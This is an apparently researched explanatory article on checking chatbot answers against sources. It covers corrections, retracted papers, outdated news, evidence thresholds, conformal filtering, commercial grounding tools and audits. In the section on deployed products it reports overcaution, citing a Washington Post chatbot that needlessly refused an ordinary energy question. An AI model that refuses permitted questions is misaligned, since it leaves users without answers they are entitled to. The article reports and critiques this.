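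How much each delay matters depends on when people ask. Suppose 1,000 people a day ask about the library, the index updates five days after the correction, and an answer stored just before the update stays in use for another 30 days. Including the two days before the correction, 37,000 people get the wrong date over 37 days, 35,000 of them after the paper has corrected it. Withdrawing the stored answer as soon as the index updates would prevent 30,000 of those wrong answers. Interest in a news story fades faster. If the number of people asking halves each day, about three quarters of the wrong answers are given before the correction, and only a message to those readers could correct what they were told.

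A correction can even spread the error, because fact-checkers usually repeat a false claim before explaining what is wrong with it, and software can pick up the claim without the verdict. In October 2024, Full Fact (2024) reported that Amazon's voice assistant Alexa had told users that a research facility in Alaska had generated the recent Northern Lights, and had attributed this claim to Full Fact, which had debunked it. Amazon fixed the answers that Full Fact had reported. Less than two weeks later, Full Fact's *Amazon’s Alexa has been giving more incorrect answers attributed to fact checkers* (2024) described the same fault in answers to new questions, this time with other fact-checkers' work. Amazon had apparently fixed individual answers but not the process that produced them.

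### Retracted scientific papers

Retracted scientific papers should be easier to catch. Journals publish a notice identifying each paper they retract, and public databases collect these notices, so a gate can look up any paper before relying on it, but many AI systems evidently don't. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) confirmed earlier findings that some chatbots used retracted research to answer questions. Labenbacher et al. (2026) concluded that freely available AI tools could not reliably detect, exclude or flag retracted papers. OpenEvidence, a tool for medical literature, gave good overviews of topics but was poor at identifying which articles had been retracted.

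Asking a chatbot whether a paper is still valid doesn't work well either. Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications that included the 50 most cited retracted papers by the German researcher Joachim Boldt. According to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, the chatbots missed retractions and gave different results for the same prompt.

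*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three models without internet access. Given the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles, the models wrongly classified 82% to 88% of them as not retracted. Less prominent retractions would probably be even harder to identify. When the models did identify a retraction, the reasons they gave were often wrong.

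False alarms were rare. Among 34,070 valid articles, Thelwall found 28 false claims of retraction based on titles and abstracts, and 55 based on full texts. But most alarms could still be false in ordinary use, because retractions are rare too. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 articles have been retracted, and a model catches 18% of those while raising false alarms at the lower of Thelwall's two rates. It would correctly flag 18 articles and wrongly flag about 82. A model's warning is therefore a good reason to look up a paper, but not enough to reject it.

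Careful reading can't replace checking a paper's status. Horizons' *AI doesn’t recognise when an article has been retracted* describes a test in which ChatGPT 4o-mini, now an old model, evaluated 217 retracted articles and failed to recognise serious mistakes in them. It rated some "world-leading". A stronger model might notice more, but invented data can look sound on the page.

Retracting a paper also doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, confidently repeating a scientific claim without accounting for its later correction. One example doesn't show how common this is. If the gate's reference still contains the withdrawn paper, the model and the reference share an error, and the gate passes it. Developers can remove a paper from a reference in minutes, but retraining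 a model takes far longer.

Journals retract papers for plagiarism or missing ethical approval as well as for errors, so a retraction doesn't prove that everything in the paper is false. The gate should stop counting the retracted paper as support and change the verdict from "supported" to "not settled" unless other evidence remains. It should then check whether that evidence is independent, since a review article may have taken the claim from the retracted paper.

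### Chatbots before and after a fact check

In an analysis published in August, Full Fact (2026) tested whether corrections reach chatbots by asking the same questions before and after its fact checks appeared. From February, its reporters put neutral questions about false claims to several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT shortly before publishing each fact check. They recorded 39 major errors in five months. A few days later, some models gave the right answer, often citing the fact check, while others were still wrong.

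Full Fact's *Fake image of Ryanair plane* explains that AI generated a picture of a Ryanair cabin with a broken window. A passenger really had nearly been sucked out of a plane, but the picture didn't match photographs of the actual damage. A gate that checked only whether the accident happened would find plenty of support and could pass a false claim about the picture.

The 39 errors don't give a general error rate, because Full Fact asked about claims that were already misleading people. A change from wrong to right also doesn't always mean that the chatbot used Full Fact's correction, since chatbots can give different answers to the same question on different days, and other outlets may have debunked the claim too. The answers that cited Full Fact are the best evidence that chatbots used its corrections.

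Chatbots can pick up new facts quickly. In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six of them 2,100 questions based on same-day reports from six regional BBC services. The best systems chose the right answer more than 90% of the time, even for events reported only hours earlier. But the questions were multiple choice, which is easier than writing an answer from scratch. Finding a new report is also easier than discarding an outdated one, because the original article and its copies often stay online after a correction.

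### Articles that were right when published

Newsrooms generally don't correct an article just because the facts have changed since it was published, so a gate that checks only for corrections will miss most outdated claims.

Early tests of AI assistants found many outdated references. In BBC research from early 2025, reported by The Decoder, Copilot presented a 2022 article as current news and ChatGPT described a dead Hamas leader as still active. Deborah Turness, then head of BBC News, said assistants appear to "not make a distinction between current and archive material", according to Press Gazette. The Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election* reports that ChatGPT repeated a £300 savings figure that Full Fact had already called out of date.

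Newer models still have the problem, though less often than those examples might suggest. For the first report on its benchmark, Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The chatbots were apparently Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the five named in TRT Haber's October 2026 article *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. People scored the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions.

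Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehoods behind the most sensitive questions. But some answers presented old information as current or didn't reflect a change in a policy or figure. Several also presented a rule from one UK nation as if it applied in all four. Full Fact wrote the benchmark answers, so its staff had to keep them up to date for the scores to be fair. With only 22 questions, the benchmark is better at revealing kinds of error than at estimating how common they are.

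The mistake about the four nations is similar to the mistake about dates. In both cases, a passage can be correct and still not support the claim, because it describes a different time or place. A gate has to check both that the words match and that the passage applies to the time and place in the question.

### Dates, expiry and recall

The reference needs at least three dates for each document: when the publisher first published it, when the publisher last changed it, and when the gate copied it. The copy date alone is a poor guide, because a page copied this morning can still contain a benefit rate from two years ago. The gate should also keep old versions. If the newspaper changes the library's closing date without posting a correction, comparing the two versions reveals the change and the answers that relied on the earlier text.

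Documents and stored answers then need expiry dates that suit the claim. If a fact changes on average once every $m$ days, and is equally likely to change at any time, the chance that it has changed within $t$ days is

$$1 - e^{-t/m} \approx \frac{t}{m}$$

when $t$ is much shorter than $m$. To keep this chance below 1%, the gate must check again after about a hundredth of the average interval. The intervals below are illustrative.

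| Claim | Average time between changes | Check again after |
|---|---|---|
| Death toll during a disaster | 12 hours | 7 minutes |
| A shop's opening hours | 1 year | 4 days |
| Who leads a government | 4 years | 15 days |
| A benefit rate set each April | Known date | That date |
| A person's birthplace | Never | No expiry |

With a single expiry period, birthplaces would be checked too often and death tolls too rarely. Real changes also cluster in time. A prime minister is much more likely to leave office in the week after an election, so the gate should shorten the period when an election is due. Where checking every few minutes is impractical, the answer can state the time of the figure ("12 deaths as of 9 a.m. on Monday"), which stays true after the toll rises.

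Expiry doesn't help with a birthplace that was wrong from the start. Correcting it requires recall, which means withdrawing stored answers when their evidence changes. The service must record which passages support each claim in a stored answer. When a publisher corrects a passage, the gate can then find the answers that relied on it, withdraw them and check them again. If the service also records evidence roots, the original sources behind those passages, it can find the websites that copied the library story and stop counting them as support for June 1.

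The gate should treat a correction as new evidence, not as certain truth, because publishers' corrections are sometimes wrong. It should accept corrections only from the original publisher or another trusted source. Otherwise, anyone could remove a true answer by posting a fake correction.

Users also need a way to report errors, and each report needs a deadline and a person responsible for it. Otherwise the reports may be handled no better than the 130 requests in Maier's study. The service should publish how many reports it received and how many it acted on, which would show much more than the number of corrections alone.

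The last step is to notify the people who received the wrong answer. A service with user accounts can add a note to the old conversation or send a message, but it must keep a record of who received which claim, which reduces users' privacy. A service without accounts can publish a searchable page of corrections, as newspapers do, although fewer of the affected people will see it. People would learn to ignore the notices if they received too many. Someone who asked when the library would close should be told that the date was wrong, but probably not that the answer misspelt the librarian's name.

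## Designing a corroboration gate

A corroboration gate needs a standard of evidence for each claim, even when its reference is up to date. A recording is enough to confirm what a minister said at a press conference, but three news reports may not be enough to accuse someone of a crime.

### The procedure

These steps turn the newsroom rules into a procedure for one drafted answer.

1. Split the draft into claims. Keep each claim's date and any attribution, such as "the ministry says", and set opinions aside.
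2. Classify each claim by type (a quotation, a count, an accusation, a settled fact) and by the harm it would do if false. Use both to set the probability of truth that the claim must reach.
3. Search for sources in a position to know. Discard retracted documents and any that are too old for this type of claim.
4. Search separately for evidence against the claim.
5. Decide whether each passage supports the exact claim, contradicts it or doesn't settle it, judging only from the passage.
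6. Group the passages by evidence root and count each group once.
7. Estimate the probability that the claim is true, then choose an action:
   - State the claim if its probability is high enough and no credible source contradicts it.
   - Attribute it if credible sources disagree, or if the evidence falls short but naming the source would prevent most of the harm.
   - Refer it to a person if it matters to the answer, could do serious harm and still lacks enough evidence.
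   - Withhold it in all other cases.
8. Reread the whole answer to check that it still answers the question and doesn't mislead. Record the passages behind each claim so that later corrections can reach it.

Step 4 needs its own search because a query that contains the drafted claim mostly returns pages that repeat it. To check a death toll of 14, the gate should search for the accident and "death toll", not for "14 dead".

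### How sure the gate needs to be

Suppose that showing a true claim is worth $B$, showing a false one costs $C$, and leaving the claim out is worth nothing. If the claim has probability $p$ of being true, the expected value of stating it is $pB - (1-p)C$. This is above zero when

$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

If a false claim does nine times as much harm as a true one does good, the gate should let a claim through only when its probability of being true exceeds 0.9. If it does 99 times as much harm, the threshold is 0.99. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes the same rule for tests of AI models. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above $t$.

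The rule is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that the claim is true must exceed $C/B$. From this, we can work out how many independent sources a claim needs. The table assumes even starting odds and, as in the earlier arithmetic, sources that each multiply the odds by four.

| Cost of a false claim, relative to the value of a true one | Probability required | Independent sources needed |
|---|---|---|
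| 3 times | 75% | 1 |
| 9 times | 90% | 2 |
| 99 times | 99% | 4 |
| 999 times | 99.9% | 5 |

The newsroom two-source rule therefore suits claims of moderate importance. It is too strict for trivial claims, and too lenient for grave ones unless the sources are much better than these. For example, one court record could be stronger evidence than five witnesses.

Nobody can measure $B$ and $C$ exactly, and they often affect different people. A reader gains a little from learning that a named man committed a crime, but if he didn't, the man suffers nearly all the harm. Any fixed threshold implies a judgement about how $B$ compares with $C$, so designers have to make that judgement openly.

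Leaving a question unanswered can also do harm, for instance when a driver asks whether a road has flooded. If that harm is $W$, the threshold falls to $(C-W)/(B+C)$. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) derives this version with $B = 1$ and mostly uses $W = 2$. Setting $W = 2$ lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 when the harm from a false claim, $C$, is 9, but only from 0.99 to 0.97 when it is 99.

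Lei and colleagues also tested how well 20 models weigh such costs. Half of their 15,000 questions were answerable and half were best refused, and AI judges estimated how harmful a mistake on each would be. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75% of the answerable questions, against 61% for the older GPT-5. But it declined only 62% of those it should have refused, against 80% for GPT-5, and its overall score was slightly lower. A more capable model doesn't necessarily make better decisions about when to answer.

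Writing the threshold into the model's instructions may not work either. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models. Adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 then changed that rate by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to the option to abstain rather than to the threshold.

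Larger models do better, but not well enough. Moon cites an earlier test in which four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than if they had never answered. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a way to train models to follow such thresholds. Until such training proves reliable, ordinary software rather than the model should compare the probability with the threshold.

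That software needs a realistic probability. When Moon used one set of trivia questions to convert the models' confidence into probabilities and applied the result to another set, the outside threshold did worse at 0.75 than offering the model the option to abstain. Designers therefore have to calibrate the gate on the kinds of claims it will check, so that about 90% of the claims it scores at 0.9 are true.

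### Four claims about a ferry

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the sinking of the *Alder Star*, an invented ferry. The chatbot drafts four claims:

- The transport minister, Lena Marsh, said, "Every ferry will stay in port until it is safe."
- The sinking killed 14 people.
- The captain, Tom Hale, had been drinking.
- The *Titanic* sank on April 15, 1912.

| Claim | Sources found | Roots | Decision | Final wording |
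|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh's words | The ministry's recording; five news reports | One: the speech | State, using the recording | Marsh said, "Every ferry will stay in port until inspectors clear it." |
| Death toll | A coastguard statement and six newspapers quoting it (14); a hospital statement (17) | Two, which disagree | Attribute | The coastguard reported 14 deaths at 9 a.m. on Tuesday. At noon, a hospital said it had received 17 bodies. |
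| Hale's drinking | A tabloid quoting an unnamed crew member; three websites repeating it | One: the crew member | Withhold, or refer to an editor | None |
| *Titanic* date | An encyclopedia | Many, including official inquiries | State | The *Titanic* sank on April 15, 1912. |

One root is enough for the quotation because the recording captures the event itself, and the claim is only that Marsh said these words, not that the ferries will stay in port. The draft had put a paraphrase inside quotation marks. A judge model might have accepted it because the meaning is close, but an exact comparison with the recording's transcript finds the difference.

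For the death toll, seven pages give 14 and one gives 17, so a gate that counted pages would choose 14, which is probably outdated. Giving the source and time of each figure lets the reader see that the count is still rising. If the coastguard then confirmed the hospital's figure, the gate could allow the statement that at least 17 people had died.

The accusation has to meet the highest standard. If a false accusation does 999 times as much harm as a true one does good, the gate should require a 99.9% probability that the accusation is true. Starting from even odds, the crew member's account raises the probability to 80%, and a second, independent crew member's account would raise it to only 94%. A published police breath test might be enough by itself.

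Attribution wouldn't solve the problem. "A crew member says the captain had been drinking" is accurate, but it could damage Hale almost as much as stating the claim as fact. Attributing the death toll, however, would reduce the harm of an error, because readers can see that the number is provisional.

The *Titanic* date needs only one lookup. A mistake would do little harm, and so many people have examined the sinking that a shared error is unlikely.

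The final reading in step 8 is mainly to catch problems the gate has caused. If the draft's next sentence were "Police arrested him on Wednesday", removing the accusation could leave "him" referring to nobody, or to the wrong person. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) makes it a formal requirement that the remaining claims be coherent as well as factual. The gate could add that investigators have not announced a cause, but only if a source supports that statement too.

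### Searching only when the evidence is uncertain

A full search for every claim would be slow. SAFE can make 13 calls to models and search engines to check one claim, so an answer with 20 claims would take up to 260 calls. Limiting the search to five of the claims would reduce the maximum to 65.

*Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (Vinod, 2026) describes a system that checks a scientific claim against one document, such as the summary of a medical paper, and searches the web only for the parts of the claim whose support is unclear. A language model splits the claim into facts of at most 25 words, and a smaller model estimates the probability that the closest passage supports each one. The system accepts facts that score 0.80 or more and rejects those that score 0.25 or less. For facts in between, it searches trusted sites such as PubMed and the World Health Organization,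 then scores the fact again with the new evidence. If the web evidence contradicts the document, the system gives no verdict.

The full system had an F1 score of 66.7% on 300 biomedical claims. F1 combines precision with the share of relevant cases found. The score was 62.0% without the web search and 60.3% without splitting claims into facts. GPT-5 Mini with ordinary web search, a much simpler design, scored 65.8%. With only 300 claims, chance could explain the full system's 0.9-point lead.

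Vinod reports that the system searched for only a minority of facts. The result shows that some searching helps, but Vinod doesn't compare this with searching for every fact, so we can't tell whether selective searching works as well.

Selecting by uncertainty has a more serious weakness for a corroboration gate. The score measures how clearly the document supports a fact, and a false document can clearly support a false claim. Germain's blog post plainly stated that he had won the hot-dog championship, so the system would have accepted the claim without a search. The system can also count a fact as refuted when the document never mentions it, because such a fact can score below 0.25.

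A better rule would require a full search when either the uncertainty or the stakes are high. The *Titanic* date would pass with one lookup, while the accusation against Hale would need a full search no matter how clearly the tabloid stated it.

### Filtering to a chosen error rate

Conformal filtering removes the least certain claims from a set of answers until the answers meet a target, such as 90% of them containing no false claim. Mohri and Hashimoto introduced this use of an older statistical technique in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024).

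The developer first collects $n$ sample answers and labels every claim in them as true or false. A scoring model rates each claim. For each answer, the developer finds the lowest cut-off that would remove all of its false claims, then sorts these $n$ cut-offs from lowest to highest. To allow errors in a share $\alpha$ of answers, the gate uses the cut-off at position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

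where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 sample answers and a 10% error rate, that is the 90th cut-off. The gate then removes every claim in a new answer that scores no higher than this.

The guarantee holds only if the sample answers and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same mix of questions, models and sources. It also depends on how claims are labeled. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) counts a claim as correct if the reference supports it, so its guarantee does not cover whether the claim is true.

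In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the assumptions fail. They made the generous assumption that the system always retrieves a document sufficient to answer the question. Even so, when they set the cut-off using answers from GPT-4 and applied it to answers from another model, Qwen3-4B, the share of error-free answers could fall below the target, with the largest drop on maths problems.

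Chen and colleagues also replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, and the share of error-free answers fell sharply. Adding enough false claims to the sample answers brought the share back to the target, but left many more answers with no claims. An empty answer counts as error-free, so a gate can meet its target by removing every claim. They therefore recommend also reporting how many answers keep at least one claim.

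A better scoring model would help more than a stricter cut-off. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) similarly concludes that a stricter cut-off can't by itself make up for an unreliable scoring model.

Even when the guarantee holds, one answer in ten may still contain a false claim, and a wrong date counts the same as a false accusation. Conformal filtering is a reasonable choice for a large volume of similar, low-stakes claims, such as product details, but it can't replace the separate standard for accusations.

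### Fixed rules and model judges

Ordinary software should handle checks that have exact answers, such as whether a link works, whether quoted words appear in a transcript, whether dates match, and whether a source has been retracted. These checks take little compute and give the same result every time, and an engineer can find out exactly why one failed. They can't establish whether a passage implies a claim in different words, so that task needs a model.

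The model can be small. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a small model trained to detect whether one text implies another scored claims about as well as much larger language models. They say the larger models need more than 100 times as much computation, although their own estimates imply about 30 times as much for a single pass by one of them, gpt-oss-20b.

Combining the results is harder to reduce to a rule. When Vinod replaced the final judge model with a majority vote among the facts, the F1 score fell from 66.7% to 52.1%, a much bigger drop than from removing the web search. A vote gives every fact equal weight, but one false fact can make a whole claim false. A false claim that names the right drug, disease and patients but reverses the drug's effect would pass the vote three to one.

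Stack Overflow suggests a setting for the minimum number of sources required for a confident claim. The software would have to count original sources rather than documents, because otherwise the tabloid story about Hale and its three copies would meet a minimum of four.

A corroboration gate works best when models interpret passages and suggest which ones come from the same original source, while fixed rules set the thresholds and choose the action. An editor can then read and change the rule that withheld a claim, which is much harder when a judge model makes the whole decision.

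### What deployed products do

Several companies already sell or offer reference gates, and they handle missing support quite differently.

| Product | When it finds no support |
|---|---|
| Gemini's double-check | Highlights the statement but leaves it in the answer |
| Google Cloud's grounding check | Gives a low score and no citation; the developer decides what to do |
| Amazon Bedrock's grounding check | Blocks the whole response, or only reports the score |
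| Microsoft's groundedness detection | Flags the text, or rewrites it to match the source |
| *The Washington Post*'s chatbots | Decline to answer |
| Ask FT, from the *Financial Times* | Tells the user that it lacks enough information |

Gemini's double-check searched Google for each statement in an answer. According to Google, a green highlight meant that the search had found similar content, though not necessarily the content Gemini had used. Orange meant that the search had found either different content or nothing relevant, so readers couldn't tell from the colour whether a claim was contradicted or undocumented. Google's newer help page, *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, describes only a button that lists sources and doesn't mention double-check.

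Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service for developers that compares an answer with up to 200 passages. The service treats each sentence as one claim and rejects a sentence that is only partly right. For example, "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet," written about *Titanic*, gets no citation because only Winslet was in the film. A sentence passes if one passage supports it.

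Amazon's version gives each response one score for support and another for relevance, according to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*. The relevance score would catch an answer about London to a question about Tokyo. But if any part is relevant, the whole response counts as relevant, so a heavily padded answer could still pass. When a developer supplies several sources, the service evaluates them together, so its score can't show whether two of them independently support a claim.

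Microsoft's tool can act as a replacing gate. In an example from Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, a user asks for the current interest rate and the draft answer is 5%. The source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." The tool changes the answer to "The interest rate is 4.5%", which drops the date and could present an old rate as current. Microsoft advises developers to keep their sources up to date. The Decoder reported that Microsoft cautioned at launch that the tool improves consistency with the sources but doesn't guarantee accuracy.

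All three developer tools would probably pass the accusation against Hale if the developer included the tabloid article in the documents. The tools check an answer against whatever the developer provides, so the developer still has to find independent sources.

News publishers limit the reference to their own reporting. The *Post*'s first chatbot, Climate Answers, apologised and gave no answer when it found no relevant story. The *Post*'s technology chief, Vineet Khosla, told Nieman Lab, a site about the future of journalism, that "I don't know" is a good answer when a system isn't sure. Nieman Lab's *Why “Sorry, I don’t know” is sometimes the best answer* (2024) also describes a needless refusal. The chatbot declined to answer a question about generative AI's impact on energy consumption, but gave a full answer when a *Post* spokesperson asked about its impact on the power grid.

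The *Post*'s later tool, Ask The Post AI, draws on the paper's reporting since 2016 and answers only if an article scores above a relevance threshold. infoDOCKET's *Experimental Research Tools* (2024) quotes the launch announcement, which acknowledges that the tool may refuse to answer even when the *Post* has published a suitable article. The model can also misread a relevant article and give a wrong answer. In *The Washington Post: how and why we built “Ask The Post AI”*, Langsner says the hardest part is teaching the model to recognise when the paper hasn't covered a subject well enough.

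GIJN's *How Newsrooms Are Using AI Chatbots to Leverage Their Own Reporting* praises one refusal by the *Post*'s tool. Asked who ordered the assassination of Sir Henry Wilson in London in 1922, the tool gave no answer, while ChatGPT named the Irish leader Michael Collins as the likely culprit. Refusing was safer than naming Collins without qualification. A corroboration gate with access to histories of the period could improve on both responses by explaining that the question is disputed and listing who holds which view.

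Relying on one archive also limits what a tool can answer. GIJN reports that Ask FT couldn't tell a journalism professor how many cars Tesla sold in 2024. Rai, the chatbot of the Philippine news site Rappler, missed the latest stories for several weeks because of a fault in its updates. Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard researcher, warned that if a newspaper has mostly covered a government department's scandals, its chatbot may describe the department mainly in terms of scandal. She suggested that newsrooms share their archives. Sharing would also give a gate more chances to find a second root.

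The check closest to corroboration is in an older Google product, the highlighted snippets above some search results. Google announced that its systems could check whether several high-quality sources agreed on the highlighted fact. Agreement is a useful test, but it doesn't show that the sources are independent. For example, several respectable publications used the name "Brazilian aardvark" because of one student's joke.

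### Cost, delay and trust in the label

Checking an answer against supplied documents is fast. Google Cloud promises a result in under half a second. Searching for independent sources takes much longer, although a gate could reduce the wait by running searches in parallel and storing the results for common claims.

A gate can't withhold text that the reader has already seen. Many chatbots display an answer as they write it, and AWS warns that its service may mark such a response as irrelevant only after the user has received all of it. A gate could release settled, low-stakes claims immediately and hold back a death toll or an accusation until it has checked them. The *Financial Times* accepted slower answers. *Ask FT*, an article from the newspaper's consultancy, FT Strategies, says the team put credibility and quality ahead of speed.

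Referring claims to people takes far more labor. If a service gave a million answers a day and referred one in a thousand, reviewers who spent ten minutes on each would need about 167 hours a day, or 21 full-time shifts. A newsroom that uses a gate on its own drafts can manage its referrals, but a large chatbot service would usually have to withhold the claim instead.

A label can also lead people to trust a check more than they should. Google presented Gemini's double-check as "Built-in fact checking", and Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, a page of design guidance, describes a process that ended with the message "Check completed". The feature had searched the web for similar or different text, which is much less than a fact-checker does. Stack Overflow lists a 2024 *PNAS* study which found that fact checks by language models can make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

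Suppose a draft contains ten false claims, and readers would believe five of them without any label. With a "checked" label, they believe every claim the gate passes. If the gate passes one of the ten, readers believe one false claim instead of five, so their extra trust does little harm. If it passes six, they believe one more false claim than they would have without the label. The break-even point is 50%, and some of the checkers that Zheng and colleagues tested passed more than half of the unsupported claims.

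The label should therefore describe the evidence for each claim instead of certifying the whole answer. For the ferry, "14 deaths: coastguard statement, Tuesday 9 a.m." takes up little more space than "checked", and readers can see what the gate found and judge when the number might be out of date.

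## Measuring whether a gate works

A developer who labels an answer as checked needs to know how often the gate is wrong. The easiest test compares the gate's decisions with its own reference, but this treats that reference as correct and so can't detect mistakes in it. Developers should instead score a gate against a standard that doesn't depend on its reference.

### Why agreement isn't accuracy

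Suppose a model drafts 1,000 claims on subjects that the reference covers, and the gate reads every passage perfectly.

| Claims | Number | Gate's action | Scored against the reference | Scored against the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, and the reference agrees | 870 | Passes | Right | Right |
| False, and the reference has the same error | 40 | Passes | Right | Wrong |
| True, but the reference is wrong | 30 | Stops | Right | Wrong |
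| False, and the reference is right | 60 | Stops | Right | Right |

The gate has a precision of 100% when scored against the reference. Its actual precision is 870 out of 910, or 95.6%, and it has made 70 mistakes. A gate that followed a much worse reference exactly would also score 100%.

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) describes a real error of this kind. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked Copilot what NATO does, Copilot replied that the alliance had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. It accurately cited a CBC article from 2023. Sweden had joined in 2024, bringing the total to 32, but a test against that article would have marked the answer as correct.

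In *DREAM*, Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) produced the effect deliberately. They wrote 15 pairs of claims, one true and one plausible but false, and gave each claim a citation that matched it. They then replaced more and more of the true claims with false ones. An existing score, which compares claims only with their cited pages, never changed. The researchers' own score, which searches for other evidence, fell as the share of false claims rose.

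The flat score was inevitable because every false claim had a matching citation. The new score's success is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test used only 15 pairs and the researchers, most of them at AWS, were testing their own tool.

They also compared reports on 20 fast-changing subjects, such as TikTok's legal status in the US. The older criteria required a report to give the deadline for TikTok's Chinese owner to sell, but a report could meet them with an outdated deadline. Under those criteria, current reports averaged 50.02 for comprehensiveness, and reports limited to what was known in January 2025 averaged 50.04. Under the new criteria, which included the actual deadline, the averages were 79 for current reports and 45 for the limited ones.

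Agreement with the reference is still worth measuring because it shows how often the judge model misreads a passage, but developers should not call it accuracy.

### Auditing claims on both sides of the gate

Newsroom research offers a better model. In Maier's surveys, people named in the articles looked for errors, so the results didn't depend on what the reporters believed. Stray proposed that newsrooms make such checks routine by picking a couple of published stories at random each day and having the stories' sources or an uninvolved reporter check them. He estimated that checking 60 of 1,000 stories a month would measure the error rate to within about 10 percentage points. The usual margin-of-error formula gives about 12 points if half the stories contain errors.

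To apply this routine to a gate, auditors have to sample the claims it stopped as well as those it passed, because reader complaints may reveal false claims that were published but not true claims that the gate withheld. The service has to keep the original drafts so that auditors can find the stopped claims.

Auditors should see passed and stopped claims mixed together, without the gate's verdicts, because knowing that the gate stopped a claim could make them more suspicious of it. They should judge each claim by the facts on the date of the answer, as the journalists in the EBU and BBC study did. Otherwise a death toll could count as wrong because it rose later.

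To decide whether a claim is true, auditors should go to a primary record or a person with first-hand knowledge. They could check the Bob Marley Museum's own records of its opening, and ask the charities about Teixeira's donations. The charities may be able to settle a claim that Wikipedia doesn't mention.

This standard is fallible too. People forget things, and some will deny an accurate statement that embarrasses them. Official records contain clerical errors. A record that looks separate may also draw on the same original source as the reference. *FactNet* (2026) notes that some Wikipedia infoboxes, the panels of facts beside articles, take their contents from the database Wikidata. An auditor who used Wikidata to check a gate based on Wikipedia could find the same mistake in both and count it as true.

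Auditors also won't be able to settle every claim. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had three professional annotators check each of 1,913 claims from AI answers to questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. The annotators had up to ten web pages per claim, all from sites the researchers had approved in advance, and they couldn't settle 29% of the claims. An audit should count unsettled claims once as true and once as false, and report the error rate as a range. If 8 of 400 passed claims are false and another 40 are unsettled, the error rate is between 2% and 12%.

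The checks cost about $7.50 per claim, so 800 claims would cost $6,000. Phoning people would probably cost more.

An AI checker would be cheaper, but its false alarms could outnumber the real errors it finds. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports that a small checker agreed with human labels on 83% of claims in biographies, and GPT-4o on 84%. If a checker misjudged 17% of both true and false claims, and a sample of 400 passed claims contained 8 errors, the checker would flag about 73 claims, of which only about 7 would be real errors. Newer models should do better, but an AI checker is useful only if it makes far fewer mistakes than the gate.

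Someone should also recheck a sample of the auditors' decisions. The review in the EBU and BBC study covered only the problems that journalists had reported, so it could remove false alarms but not find errors the journalists had missed.

### What to report, and what to compare it with

A hypothetical gate handles 100,000 claims in a month, passing 80,000 and stopping 20,000. Auditors check 400 random claims from each group. They find 8 false claims among those it passed and 280 true claims among those it stopped. Scaling each sample up to the size of its group gives the last row of this table.

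| | True claims shown | False claims shown | Precision | True claims lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 92,400 | 7,600 | 92.4% | 0 |
| 20,000 claims withheld at random | 73,920 | 6,080 | 92.4% | 18,480 |
| Gate | 78,400 | 1,600 | 98.0% | 14,000 |

The random baseline is necessary because withholding claims can make a system look better even when they are chosen at random. If each claim were independently true 92.4% of the time, 45% of ten-claim answers would contain no errors. Deleting two claims at random from each answer would raise this to 53%. With the gate's precision, 85% of eight-claim answers would contain no errors, a real improvement over random deletion. A stricter baseline withholds the same number of claims within each topic, because a gate could otherwise beat the random baseline by refusing every question on a difficult subject.

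If the gate's precision were no better than the random baseline's, it would remove information without making the remaining claims any more accurate. Even the gate in the table is worth using only if a false claim does at least 2.3 times as much harm as a true one does good, because it stops 6,000 false claims but loses 14,000 true ones.

Developers should also report how many questions get no answer, and how many of those the assistant could have answered from the available evidence. In the EBU and BBC study, the assistants refused 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's earlier test. The lower rate is an improvement only if the additional answers are good enough.

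Averages can hide failures on particular topics. Journalists found significant issues other than sourcing problems in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, and in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war.

A gate's accuracy can also depend on how important a claim is. Niwa and colleagues found that only a quarter of the claims directly answered the question, and all six AI models they tested as checkers were less accurate on those claims than on supplementary ones. A gate could therefore have good average accuracy while failing on the claims that answer what people asked.

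The report should also break down lost true claims by language and by the groups of people they describe. A gate that uses an English-language reference might keep 95% of true claims about British politicians but only 60% of those about Indonesian politicians. It could raise precision for both groups and still make the Indonesian politicians seem to have done much less in their careers.

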